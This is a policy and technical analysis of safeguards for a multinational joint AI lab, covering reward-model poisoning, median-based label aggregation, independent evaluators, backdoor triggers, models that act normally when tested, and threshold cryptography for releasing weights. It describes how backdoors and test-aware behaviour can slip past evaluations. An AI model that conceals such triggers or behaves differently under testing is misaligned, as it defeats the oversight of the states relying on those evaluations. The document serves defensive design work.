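The checkers would catch a careless trainer but probably miss a skilled one. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, reward models trained on data that was 10 percent poisoned did as well on ordinary test pairs as models trained on clean data. When Wu reversed 10 percent of labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The checkers could also leak the held-out labels to the trainer, who could then make sure the reward model did well on them.

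The best protection against tampering by the trainer is probably to have more than one party train the reward model. Training a reward model should take far less compute than the main run, so A, B and E could each train one from the same labels, base model and settings. The three models might not match exactly, but they should score most answers alike, and investigators could examine the answers where one model's score differed from the others. Wu found that statistical tests can detect even 10 percent corruption, but the tests need several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and ordinary developers have neither. The joint lab would at least have several models. The approved reward model's hash would then go into the shared register, so that the team running reinforcement learning could not substitute another model.

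If the labels themselves were poisoned, all three trainers would reproduce the effect in their reward models. The lab could train a few more reward models, each without one state's labels, to see how much those labels had changed the scores.

### Combining five states' labels

The simplest method is to pool all the labels and train one reward model, which works roughly like taking an average. Alternatively, the lab could train a separate reward model on each state's labels and combine the five scores. It could use the median, a trimmed average that drops the highest and lowest scores, or the lowest score, so that the main model has to satisfy the least satisfied state.

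Separate models need a common scale before their scores can be compared. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to all of B's scores would not change B's predictions but would make B's lowest score look high. The five models should also start from the same base model. Otherwise some of the apparent disagreement between states would come from differences between base models, such as Gemma and Llama.

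Take the question about the island, with scores from 0 to 10. These are the scores if every state labels honestly:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out both claims | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Treats B's claim as settled | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

B then tells its labellers to exaggerate, and its scores become 0 for the even-handed answer and 10 for the one that favours B. In the last column, D does the same. Each cell gives the even-handed answer's combined score first.

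| Method | All honest | B misreports | B and D misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.2 to 5.2 | 5.0 to 5.6 | 3.8 to 6.0 |
| Trimmed average | 6.0 to 5.3 | 6.0 to 5.3 | 4.0 to 6.0 |
| Lowest score | 6 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Median | 6 to 5 | 6 to 5 | 6 to 5 |

With a plain average, B gets the result it wants by exaggerating its scores. The trimmed average resists exaggeration by B alone, but not by B and D together. Taking the lowest score stops B from raising an answer that A scores at 2, but B can still win by scoring the even-handed answer below 2. A could respond by giving B's favourite answer a 0, and the scores would then no longer distinguish the two answers.

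The median holds even if B and D act together, and fails only if E joins them. Its weakness is that it doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels. If A and C had scored the second answer at 0 because they thought it might start a war, the median would still be 5.

### What honest labels cost

A method of combining labels is strategyproof if nobody can get a final model they like better by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One maximises the labellers' total satisfaction, and the other maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeller. Under the first, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about something nobody actually cares about.

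They also worked out how much worse full protection could make the model. With k labellers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model, measured by the labellers' average satisfaction. If each of the five states counts as one labeller, the lab could be sure of no more than a fifth of the achievable satisfaction. More labels would not help, because the limit comes from a theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter ignores everyone else, and a fixed pair of options may not include a good one. This is the worst case, and states that mostly agree would lose much less.

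Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise like the median in the example. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and makes a cautious allowance for error. It is only approximately strategyproof, but the limit on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks as the number of labels grows, and halves when each labeller makes four times as many comparisons.

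The proof assumes that preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. Neither assumption quite holds for a language model. The loss from using a median instead of an average also shrinks only as the number of independent labellers grows, and the joint lab has five at most. Hiring a thousand people would not raise that number if 200 of them took the same instructions from B.

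### Disagreement or sabotage

Suppose B's labellers keep choosing the answer that treats B's claim to the island as settled. The recorded labels would be the same whether the labellers sincerely believe the claim, they are exaggerating on orders to pull the model towards B's view, or B is planting a backdoor that the island's name will trigger.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority of their own. The lab could decide which role applies to each kind of question. When labellers judge whether an answer follows the guide or gets a fact right, repeated errors count against them. On a question of values, B's labellers may be there to speak for B, in which case siding with B is part of their job and an attack is easier to hide.

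Agreement statistics may not expose an attack either. Suppose honest labellers agree 63 percent of the time and B reverses 5 percent of its labels at random. B's agreement with the others falls to 61.7 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 pairs. If B supplies a fifth of all labels, the reversed ones would make up 1 percent of the total. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, poisoning that share was enough to corrupt the reward model, though not the final model.

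To poison 5 percent of the total, B would have to reverse a quarter of its labels, and its agreement would fall to 56.5 percent. That would not be clear evidence of cheating, because the volunteers in Wu's experiment, who had no reason to cheat, agreed with the existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time. Wu also cites research in which more than 30 percent of examples showed disagreement with systematic causes rather than random noise.

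Asking the labellers to explain their choices would not help much, because a dishonest labeller can prepare a good reason and even a sincere one can give a false reason. When Wu's volunteers failed to notice a swap, they justified the choice they had not made, and these explanations were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write.

Investigators would learn more by checking who wrote the prompts, whether the odd labels cluster around one phrase, and whether they all began in the same week. They could also show B's labellers the same question with A's and B's names swapped. Labellers who applied the guide evenly would choose the same kind of answer both times. This test would reveal partiality, but it might not show whether the cause was patriotism or sabotage.

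The lab can limit B's influence without knowing B's motive, because a median works the same way whatever the motive. For the most contested topics, the states could also negotiate the answer openly and write it into the guide. They might agree, for instance, that the model must always set out both claims to the island. A label that favours B's claim would then break a rule that B had signed, so the lab could discard the label without accusing anyone of sabotage.

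## Keeping evaluators independent of the training team

After training, evaluators test the candidate model, and their report is the last new evidence the signatory states receive before deciding whether to release the model. The report is worth little if B's training engineer can learn the test questions in advance, or if the evaluators answer to someone who has a deadline for finishing the model.

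Independence has several parts, and an evaluator can have some of them without the others:

- a separate reporting line, so that nobody responsible for the schedule can overrule the evaluators
- a budget that the training team cannot cut
- a career that does not depend on the training team's goodwill
- enough access to the model and its records
- test material that the training team has not seen
- the power to halt a release.

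### Nuclear plants, spacecraft and banks

American nuclear plants follow *Appendix B to Part 50*, federal quality-assurance rules from 1970. Quality-assurance staff must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", but the rules do not require them to have a separate employer. Someone other than the original designer must check a design, though the checker may work for the same organisation. A plant may also set hold points, stages beyond which work cannot proceed until a named representative consents. In an AI project, the release of a model would be a natural hold point.

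In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a streamlined version of these rules that plants could choose instead, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

NASA separates its checkers further from the people they check. *SWE-141*, a page in its software engineering handbook, requires independent review of the software for human spaceflight, for projects costing over $1 billion and for some smaller projects. The reviewers must not have worked on the software, and they cannot belong to a company associated with the developer. They have their own chain of command, choose what to analyse and how, and have a budget that the developers do not control.

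The separate budget matters because, as the National Academies warn, tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checking when they should expand it. NASA is still partly exposed to this pressure, because if it cannot afford to review a project that qualifies, the project must pay for the review itself or ask for a waiver.

NASA's reviewers, however, cannot keep their tests secret from the project they review. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) requires them to let the project's managers and engineers monitor their plans, examine their source data and audit their methods. The reviewers give their findings to the project's management, which decides how to proceed. This openness makes sense when programmers want to hear about a fault before a spacecraft launches, but in an AI project, an engineer who had planted a backdoor would use it to find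 out what the tests cover.

Banks use statistical models to estimate risks such as loan losses, and American regulators want someone to challenge those models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls this "effective challenge". The challenger needs the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Barings' internal auditors lacked that standing, since managers did not act on their advice about Leeson.

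The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued this guidance in April 2026 to update a version from 2011. It is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI. It also lets a bank that urgently needs a model use it before validation is complete, provided the bank takes extra care. A bank can usually withdraw a bad model after some losses, but the joint lab could not recall released weights.

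According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it. That is reasonable when everyone involved wants an accurate result. How the review is organised matters much more in a joint lab, where one of the reviewers may want the evaluation to reach a wrong answer.

### Independent of the team, or of the states?

NASA can make reviewers independent of a project by having them report to someone else at NASA. The joint lab has no equivalent, because the only authorities above it are the five governments. Its evaluators must report either to the lab's director, who has to deliver the model on time, or to a state.

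Requiring only that a different person do the checking, which is the minimum in the nuclear rules, would therefore not achieve much. B's evaluator may never have met B's training engineer, but both could be taking orders from the same ministry. A's engineers on the training team are independent of B, but they may be reluctant to report a fault that would waste six months of their own work.

Career ambitions create the same conflict. An evaluator employed by the lab may hope to join the training team one day, since it probably has more prestige. The lab could prevent this by giving evaluators a single fixed term and barring them from training jobs for some years afterwards. But then they would have to find work elsewhere when the term ended, quite possibly with their own government.

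For each test, the lab has to decide which dependence would do more harm. All five states want to know how well the model writes code, so the main pressure on that test comes from the schedule. The pressure on a test of whether the model secretly favours B comes from B.

### Three ways to organise the evaluators

The lab could use one mixed team, a separate team from each state, or an outside body.

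| Design | Who holds the test questions | B's easiest way to learn them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed team | The whole team | Ask its own evaluator | No test is secret from any state |
| Parallel national teams | Each state holds its own | Penetrate four separate offices | Five times the work, and more false alarms |
| Outside body | The body's staff | Bribe or coerce one employee | Five rivals must agree on who runs it |

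**A mixed team** is cheapest, and its members can watch one another. If B's evaluator ran a weak version of a test, A's evaluator might notice. Each side could try to keep some questions secret by writing its own and hiding them from the others, but the sides would then in effect be parallel teams.

**Parallel teams** make it much harder to train a model to pass evaluations. Suppose a backdoor favours state B, and each of the other four states has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. The true figure would be lower, since the teams would have read the same research and tend to miss the same things.

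False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the five teams has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, at least one will do so 23 percent of the time. A state could also raise an alarm to block a model for strategic reasons. A team that reports a fault should therefore hand over the prompts that produced it, so the other teams can try them on the same model file. A bad answer that all five teams can reproduce is strong evidence of a fault, whatever the motive of the state that found it.

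Some states already have suitable teams. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Since 2025, its American counterpart's remit has included looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. If A's team came from such an institute, it would be used to treating B with suspicion, though A might also use what it learned to attack models that B had built alone. The institutes have an international network, which first met in November 2024, but China was not a founding member, so cooperation within the network is weak evidence that rivals could test a model together.

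**An outside body** comes closest to NASA's arrangement. The five states could pay for several years of its work in advance, so that none could punish a bad report by withholding money. It would be independent of the training team and formally independent of every state. But states could still put pressure on its staff through their citizenship or families, and the host country's police could act against its office. It would also hold all the secret questions in one place.

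The lab could combine the designs. A mixed team could measure ordinary performance, where the states have little reason to deceive one another. National teams could look for backdoors and secret loyalties with their own questions. If a smaller state such as E could not staff a team, an outside body that E trusted could be worth adding.

National teams can't take the weights home, so they have to bring their questions to the shared cluster, where the host's administrators might read them. The order of events then becomes important:

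1. The training team declares the candidate finished, and all five states record its hash.
2. Each national team loads its questions onto an isolated machine that runs the candidate.
3. Each team sends its findings directly to all five states, so that neither the lab's director nor another team can edit them.
4. If the training team changes the model, the states treat it as a new candidate and write new questions, because the old ones may have leaked.

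Without the first step, the training team could adjust the model to the questions and submit it again. The fourth step adds work to testing, since good questions take time to write. The lab could reuse questions that would do little harm if leaked, such as routine arithmetic tests.

The power to halt requires fewer procedures because the quorum of four for releases already lets either alliance refuse. An evaluator mainly needs the right to impose a short delay and to present a finding to all five signatories.

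### How much the evaluators need to see

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds partial information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, and may allow the evaluator to fine-tune the model. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the weights, the training data and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

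Lamerton and Roger's audits suggested that black-box access alone may achieve little. Hurel and colleagues also cite the risk that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs will misjudge which feature of a question caused an answer. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model responds negatively to questions about tariffs when the name of A's trade ministry is the actual cause.

Companies have not settled how much access to give outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving them "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on what counts as sufficient access. Some developers allow outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

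A joint lab should write its own definition into the founding agreement, before anyone has a particular model to protect. The agreement could let every national team query each candidate model without limit, and let a few members of each team read the weights and training data. Those few should also see the register of datasets, the log of commands on the cluster and the reward model. If the log showed a restart from an unexpected checkpoint, they would know which two versions of the model to compare.

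### What testing can miss

Suppose a national team asks the candidate model 10,000 questions typical of a ministry's work and finds nothing wrong. If the model failed on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. So the team can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 questions of that kind. A government that sent it a million such requests a day could still get up to 300 bad answers daily.

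Even this modest assurance covers only accidental faults, because whoever plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that ordinary questions do not contain. If the trigger is a phrase of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible phrases. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Evaluators with the weights may be able to search more efficiently, and phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activate the backdoor too. But the trigger could also be a date, a file format or a combination of topics, and nobody can list all the possibilities.

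The model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. B's engineer could arrange this deliberately by training the model to act normally whenever a request looks like a test. Test questions are often tidier than real ones and seldom include long correspondence. A model might also learn to conceal its aims without anyone intending it. Hurel and colleagues treat such scheming as a separate category of risk because it comes from the model's training and not from an outside attacker.

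Realistic tests would help against both. A's team could copy the software its trade ministry uses and fill it with old files, so that the model had fewer clues that it was being tested. National teams have an advantage here, because A knows what its own ministry's work looks like and B's engineer may not. However, A would have to bring those files to a cluster that B's staff help to run, and A would be most willing to share the files that least resemble the work it wants to protect.

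When inspectors cannot adequately inspect a product, the nuclear rules require the plant to monitor the methods, equipment and people that made it. Where neither kind of check is enough alone, the plant must use both. The joint lab is in the same position because it cannot adequately inspect a model for backdoors. A clean test report is a reason to release a model only if the controls on data, code and reward models also held, so the evaluators should state in the same report which records of those controls they checked.

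### Whether deep access creates more insiders

If each of the five states had ten evaluators with white-box access, 50 people besides those who trained the model could steal the weights. Companies give much the same reason for keeping outsiders away, and weights have leaked before. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

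Permission to read a model carries different risks from permission to change it. Hurel and colleagues built a matrix of access types and risks from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The matrix rates the risk of theft as high for people who can read a model's internals, but does not list manipulation as a risk for them. It rates the risk of manipulation as high for people who can write to the internals. The ratings are expert judgments from a project that Google funded, but this distinction follows from what each kind of access allows.

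Evaluators sometimes need to change a model, for example to see whether a little fine-tuning brings out hidden behaviour. They can do this on a copy, which the lab deletes afterwards. The signatories would release only the file whose hash they recorded before testing began, so nothing an evaluator did to the copy would reach the five governments.

Theft is harder to rule out, but the lab can require evaluators to work where the weights are stored. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves that do not allow exports, hardware keys, and credentials that expire automatically. With the hardware limit on outgoing data in the SL5 draft standard, an evaluator could read any part of the weights but could not take much out. The lab could also admit two people per state instead of ten.

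Another reply applies only to a joint lab. B already has engineers on the training team, so giving it a few evaluators would only slightly increase what it could steal or change, while A's evaluators would greatly increase the chance of catching B.

Some of the recommended protections would not carry over to the joint lab. Hurel and colleagues wrote for companies that give private evaluators access by contract, and their study excluded government regulators. Several of their controls rely on the evaluator promising, for example, to destroy data afterwards or to report a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. A company can sue an evaluator who breaks such a promise, but the joint lab could do little to one who broke it on B's orders.

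An evaluator can do harm without stealing or changing anything. Suppose country B's evaluator discovers a phrase that makes the model ignore its safeguards, and tells only B's intelligence service. B could then use the phrase against the other four governments without having planted a backdoor. The other national teams might find the same phrase, but the lab could not count on it.

Recording every evaluator's session would make this riskier for B, but the recordings would also expose each state's secret questions. The lab could have each team's machine encrypt its recording. It could then open all five on the same day, after the last tests and before the vote on release, so that A's team could check whether B's evaluators had left anything they saw out of their report. The states would have to write new questions for the next candidate, as they would after any leak.

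## Threshold cryptography for releasing model weights

After the evaluators report and the states vote, someone still has to copy the file containing the weights. If that file is stored unencrypted, whoever administers the disk can ignore the vote. Threshold cryptography divides a secret key among several parties so that they can use it only if at least a chosen number of them take part. The lab can use it to keep the weights unreadable until enough states have taken part.

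### Three kinds of release

Releasing the weights can mean loading them, handing them over or publishing them. Loading puts them on the lab's own chips, so that evaluators can test the model or ministries can send it questions. This happens often, and the lab can reverse it by switching the chips off. Two of the three sides (A and C; B and D; E) could approve loading, as they do other commands on the cluster.

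A member state that receives a copy of the weights can run the model on its own machines. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires any transfer over the limit on outgoing data to travel on encrypted physical media, so a courier would probably carry the weights on drives. This kind of release needs the quorum of four because no state could prove that it had returned every copy.

Publishing the weights gives them to everyone, and RAND (2024) points out that securing particular copies then has no value. Publication should also require at least four signatures, but this rule would give little protection after a handover, because any state with a usable copy could publish it alone.

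### A short key for a very large file

The weights might take up 10 terabytes, too much to divide conveniently among five governments. The machine that saves them can instead encrypt the file with a random 256-bit key, which is short enough to write on one line. The file is useless without the key, so the lab can store it almost anywhere and only has to guard the key.

Shamir found a way to avoid two problems with cutting the key into five pieces of about 51 bits and giving one to each state. Four states acting together would have only 51 bits left to guess, which a large computer could manage, and if any state lost its piece, the others would have to guess it.

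His method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose that A, B and E each hold a share for their side, that any two of them should be able to recover the key, and that the key is the number 13. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 after each step and keeping the remainder.

1. Somebody picks a random slope, say 10. The line is 13 + 10x, and the secret is its height at x = 0.
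2. A receives the height at x = 1, which is 23, or 6 modulo 17. B receives the height at x = 2, which is 33, or 16. E receives the height at x = 3, which is 43, or 9.
3. Whoever made the line destroys it.

A and E can now recover the secret without B. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the height rises from 6 to 9, so twice the slope is 3. The slope is 10, because 2 × 10 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. The secret is the height at x = 0, one step back from A's point, which is 6 − 10 = −4, or 13 modulo 17.

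B alone knows only that its share is 16. A secret of 0 with a slope of 8 would produce that share, and so would a secret of 1 with a slope of 16. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the slope was chosen at random, so B has learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer would not help. A real scheme replaces 17 with a prime number larger than the key. To require four states out of five, it replaces the line with a curve that takes four points to determine.

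Shamir also showed how to change the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same starting point. With a slope of 4, the new shares are 0, 4 and 8. If B stole A's old share of 6 and combined it with its own new share of 4, it would get 8, which is not the secret. This protects the lab only if A destroys its old share before B can steal it, because B will have kept its own old share and could combine the two to recover the secret.

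### Doing without a trusted dealer

The line had to be chosen by a dealer, and no one in a joint lab can safely be given that role. The dealer could remember the 13, or give E a false share, and E wouldn't discover that it was false until it needed to use it.

In 1987, Paul Feldman published a way to catch false shares. The dealer disguises the two numbers that define the line by raising a public number to the power of each, then publishes the results. With 8 as the public number and arithmetic modulo 103, 8¹³ is 30 and 8¹⁰ is 93. To check its share of 6, A computes 8⁶, which is 9, and multiplies 30 by 93, which is also 9 modulo 103. The results match because multiplying 8¹³ by 8¹⁰ gives 8²³, which equals 8⁶ because powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps modulo 103. For their own checks, B multiplies 30 by 93 twice and E three times. Anyone could get from 30 back to 13 by trying every power, but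 with numbers of realistic size, no known method on an ordinary computer is fast enough.

The states can also generate the key together, so that nobody ever holds all of it. Suppose A secretly picks the line 4 + 3x, B picks 7 + 5x and E picks 2 + 2x. Each sends the other two the height of its line at their points, and they can use Feldman's check on what they receive. At x = 1, A adds its own 7, B's 12 and E's 4 to get 23, which is 6 modulo 17. This is the same share as before, because the three lines add up to 13 + 10x. No state knows the key, 13, because each knows only its own starting number. They can all work out the public number 30, which can be used to encrypt but not to decrypt.

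### Opening and signing with a divided key

Suppose the lab has just saved a candidate model. The machine encrypts the weights under a fresh file key, locks that key with the public number 30, and erases its own unlocked copy of the key. To lock the key, the machine picks a random number, say 3. Working modulo 103, it stores 8³ = 100 beside the file and disguises the file key with 30³ = 14. Anyone who knew the secret number 13 could compute 100¹³ = 14 and remove the disguise.

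Nobody knows the key, 13, but A can raise 100 to the power of its share, 6, which gives 8, and E can do the same with its share, 9, which gives 93. The machine opening the file multiplies 8¹⁰ by 93⁸ and gets 14. (The powers 10 and 8 depend only on which two parties take part; 10 × 6 + 8 × 9 is 132, or 13 modulo 17.) This method, called threshold decryption, lets A and E open one file without revealing their shares, and their approval applies only to that file. In Shamir's original example, by contrast, a company's signing device briefly assembles the whole key and then has to destroy it.

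Threshold signatures apply the same idea to approval. States can use a divided signing key to prove to a server or a government that enough of them approved a particular file. In FROST, a scheme described in the 2024 internet specification RFC 9591, each participant commits to one-time random numbers, then uses them and its share of the key to compute a piece of the signature. A coordinator adds the pieces together into a single ordinary signature that anyone can check against a single public key. If a participant sends a bad piece, the coordinator can tell whose it was. The signed message should include the file's hash, the recipient and the purpose. Otherwise, B could present an approval for testing as an approval for handover.

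A finished FROST signature does not show who took part, so if the model later turned out to contain a backdoor, state A could deny to its rivals that it had approved it. The lab should therefore also keep each state's own signature in the shared register. With only five states, it could even have its machines count separate signatures instead of using threshold signatures. The main advantage of threshold signatures is that a chip can store one public key for years while the people and shares behind it change.

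These techniques are well known but not yet fully standardised. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, asked the public for proposals on behalf of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST had received 60 preliminary write-ups by October 2026, including one for FROST and several that divide keys for ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. FROST and the toy example above would not resist a large quantum computer. Full submissions, with open-source code and test results, are still to come. Brandao (2025), in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, told prospective submitters to prove that their schemes withstand active attacks, in which participants break the rules as well as eavesdrop. B would be that kind of participant. B might also want its own cryptographers to check anything an American agency recommended,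 which the open process would allow.

### Two of three sides

In the example, A held the share, 6, for its whole alliance. If A gives C a copy, either of them can act for the alliance. To require both to agree, A can instead keep 11 and give C 12. These add up to 23, which is 6 modulo 17, and neither number alone reveals anything about the share.

Shamir suggested another method, which is to give important people more pieces. In his example, three pieces sign a cheque, and the company's president holds three and can sign alone. The joint lab would have to make sure that no side ever reached the threshold. It could set the threshold at three and give E two pieces and every other state one:

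| States taking part | Pieces | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | No |
| E | 2 | No |
| A and B | 2 | No |
| A and E | 3 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 3 | Yes |

This is slightly stricter than requiring two of three sides, because the two rivals also need an ally or E. It may be harder to get the parties to accept, since it visibly gives E twice as many shares as anyone else. Under either method, if C fell out with A, the lab would have to issue new shares, because nobody can ensure that C deletes its old ones.

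### The internet's root key

A similar arrangement has protected the root key of the domain name system since 2010. The system translates names, such as those in web addresses, into the numbers that computers use, and digital signatures let a computer check that a translation is genuine. The chain of signatures ends in the root key, which an organisation called IANA keeps at two sites, in California and Virginia.

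IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven keyholders to be present to activate the hardware that holds the root zone's signing key. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to rebuild it. None may be affiliated with the organisations that run the system. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current keyholders from 17 countries. A Chinese keyholder has held a recovery share since 2010, and a Russian served from 2010 to 2023. The keyholders are volunteers from the internet's technical community and don't represent their governments, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how rival states would behave.

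The ceremonies are slow and public. The timetable in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) set aside four and a half hours on 12 November in Virginia to sign keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA has published the ceremony's script, computer logs and camera footage.

Davies recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe would not open on the day before the February 2020 ceremony and took about 20 hours to drill into. Then the pandemic stopped most of the keyholders from travelling. Four of them transferred their credentials to IANA's staff, which gave the staff more than the three they needed. The staff acted for these keyholders in April while the keyholders took part remotely. IANA also signed enough material for nine months instead of three.

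This was a sensible response to a pandemic, and nobody seems to have abused it. But if a crisis between A and B closed the borders, the joint lab's host might also offer to hold everyone's credentials. Threshold decryption makes that offer easier to refuse, because signatories can do their part of the calculation at home and send in the result.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

In its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) divided the key to the encrypted votes among three trustees and required all three parts for decryption, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. According to the association's announcement, reposted by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, one trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could learn the result. Heise online's *WTF* reports that the IACR had to repeat a month of voting for seven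 positions.

*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the IACR reran the election with a two-out-of-three rule. Any two trustees can now read the votes, which is the risk the IACR had set out to exclude. The lab faces the same trade-off in choosing its quorums, but it could lose the product of an entire training run, rather than the month that the IACR lost.

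A member state could also lose its share on purpose, and nobody could prove the loss was deliberate. If opening the file takes four of the five shares, two allied states could lock it permanently by losing theirs. IANA makes its recovery shareholders prove once a year that they still have their shares. The lab could do this monthly by having every state help to open a dummy file. If one share was missing, the other four states could issue a new set before a second was lost.

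### After the file is open

A quorum controls whether the weights are decrypted, but not what happens to them afterwards. Anyone with access to the decrypted weights can copy them repeatedly, and running a copy is far cheaper than training a model. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens.

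Cryptography alone enforces only the lowest quorum that can decrypt the weights, so it cannot enforce the lab's different quorums for different kinds of release. If two sides can decrypt the weights to run them on the cluster, those two sides have everything they need to send a copy home. The rule requiring four signatures for a handover then depends on guards, administrators and the limit on outgoing data.

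One remedy is to decrypt the weights only inside a chip that will not give them up. It depends on attestation, in which a chip proves to someone far away what it is and which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret identity key into each chip, where the owner of the computer cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts, it records the hash of its software and signs that record with the identity key.
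3. Each signatory checks from home that the chip is genuine and that its software is the version the states approved.
4. The signatories encrypt their partial results so that only this chip can read them. The chip combines them and recovers the file key.
5. The chip decrypts the weights internally, and encrypts them again before they pass to another chip or to the host computer's memory.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar arrangement for testing a rival's model, in which only code that both countries have approved may run and neither sees the other's secrets. In the joint lab, this arrangement could replace handovers altogether. B could run the model for its ministries on sealed chips in its own capital without possessing a readable copy.

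The approved software must not itself leak the weights, since a program that prints them as its output would pass attestation if the states had signed it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could also get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. They suggest having the chip's own firmware attest to the whole sequence of operations, or permitting only a few programs that experts have checked in combination. They judge that current chips have no built-in defence against such combinations.

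### Licences that lapse

Sealed chips could also require a licence that expires to run the model. A quorum would sign each licence, which would name the chip and the file. When the licence ran out, the chip would erase the file key and stop running the model. To renew it, the chip would send the signatories a fresh random number to include in the new licence, so that nobody could reuse an old licence.

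This is the closest a joint lab could come to a permissive action link. B's officials would have the chips in their own building but could not run the model without a code from elsewhere. Unlike with a permissive action link, the code would come from several states instead of a single authority.

The chip could end a licence after a set number of tokens rather than a set time, because whoever owns the building might slow or stop the chip's clock. A ministry that handles a million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would use up a licence for 30 billion tokens in about a month.

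The root key already works on a similar principle. Under IANA's policy, signatures may be valid for at most 21 days, so if the ceremonies stopped for long enough, the signatures would run out and computers that check them would start to reject addresses. IANA therefore made nine months' worth of signatures when the pandemic began.

Member states would have the same reason to want long licences, especially if their armed forces used the model. General Lemnitzer feared that American forces could be cut off from their codes, and A might similarly fear that the others would let its licence lapse during a dispute. If renewal took four signatures, either alliance could switch off every ministry's model by doing nothing. Requiring approval from only two of the three sides would be safer, though B's alliance and E could still cut off A's alliance. A state that found this intolerable would insist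 on a readable copy of the weights. A one-year licence might persuade it to accept sealed chips instead, but the other states would have little control until the licence expired.

### What the chips cannot yet guarantee

All of this assumes that the building's owners cannot extract the chip's secrets, which the makers of current AI chips do not promise. In 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract attestation keys from machines with Intel processors. They showed that an extracted key also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. B could use such a key to make an unprotected machine look like a sealed one, and the signatories would then send their partial results to a computer that gave B the weights.

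Scher and Thiergart likewise doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state. They describe an add-on, a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. A manufacturer that kept copies of the identity keys could also impersonate its own chips. If the chips came from a company in A, B would have to trust both that company and A's government, which might give the company orders.

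For network encryption, the SL5 draft puts two devices from different suppliers in series, so that one dishonest supplier cannot defeat the encryption alone. The lab cannot easily do the same for its AI chips, because the chips have to hold the weights in readable form to compute with them.

### If the host seizes the site

Suppose A hosts the cluster and its police take over the building. The encrypted archive should be safe from them, because although A and C have their own shares, the shares of B, D and E are in those states' capitals, where A's police cannot go. The lab should not copy IANA, which keeps its activation cards in safe deposit boxes at the site and whose policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for all of them. Someone who controlled the building and had time to drill open the boxes would apparently need very little from the keyholders abroad.

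The weights are much more exposed while in use. During a training run they are in the chips' memory for months, and A's technicians could keep the power on while they attacked the hardware. Short licences would limit the time they had. If the chips needed a new licence every six hours, B, D and E could stop signing, and the chips would erase their keys when the current licence expired. A broken network cable would also make them erase their keys, but the states could reload the encrypted checkpoints. With current chips, the other states should probably assume that A would get the weights even with short licences.

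The others' access to the model would depend on their backups. Each state could keep an encrypted copy at home. B, D and E could continue without A and C if any three key shares could decrypt a copy, but not if decryption took four. In that case, A might have the only usable copy of a model that all five had paid for.

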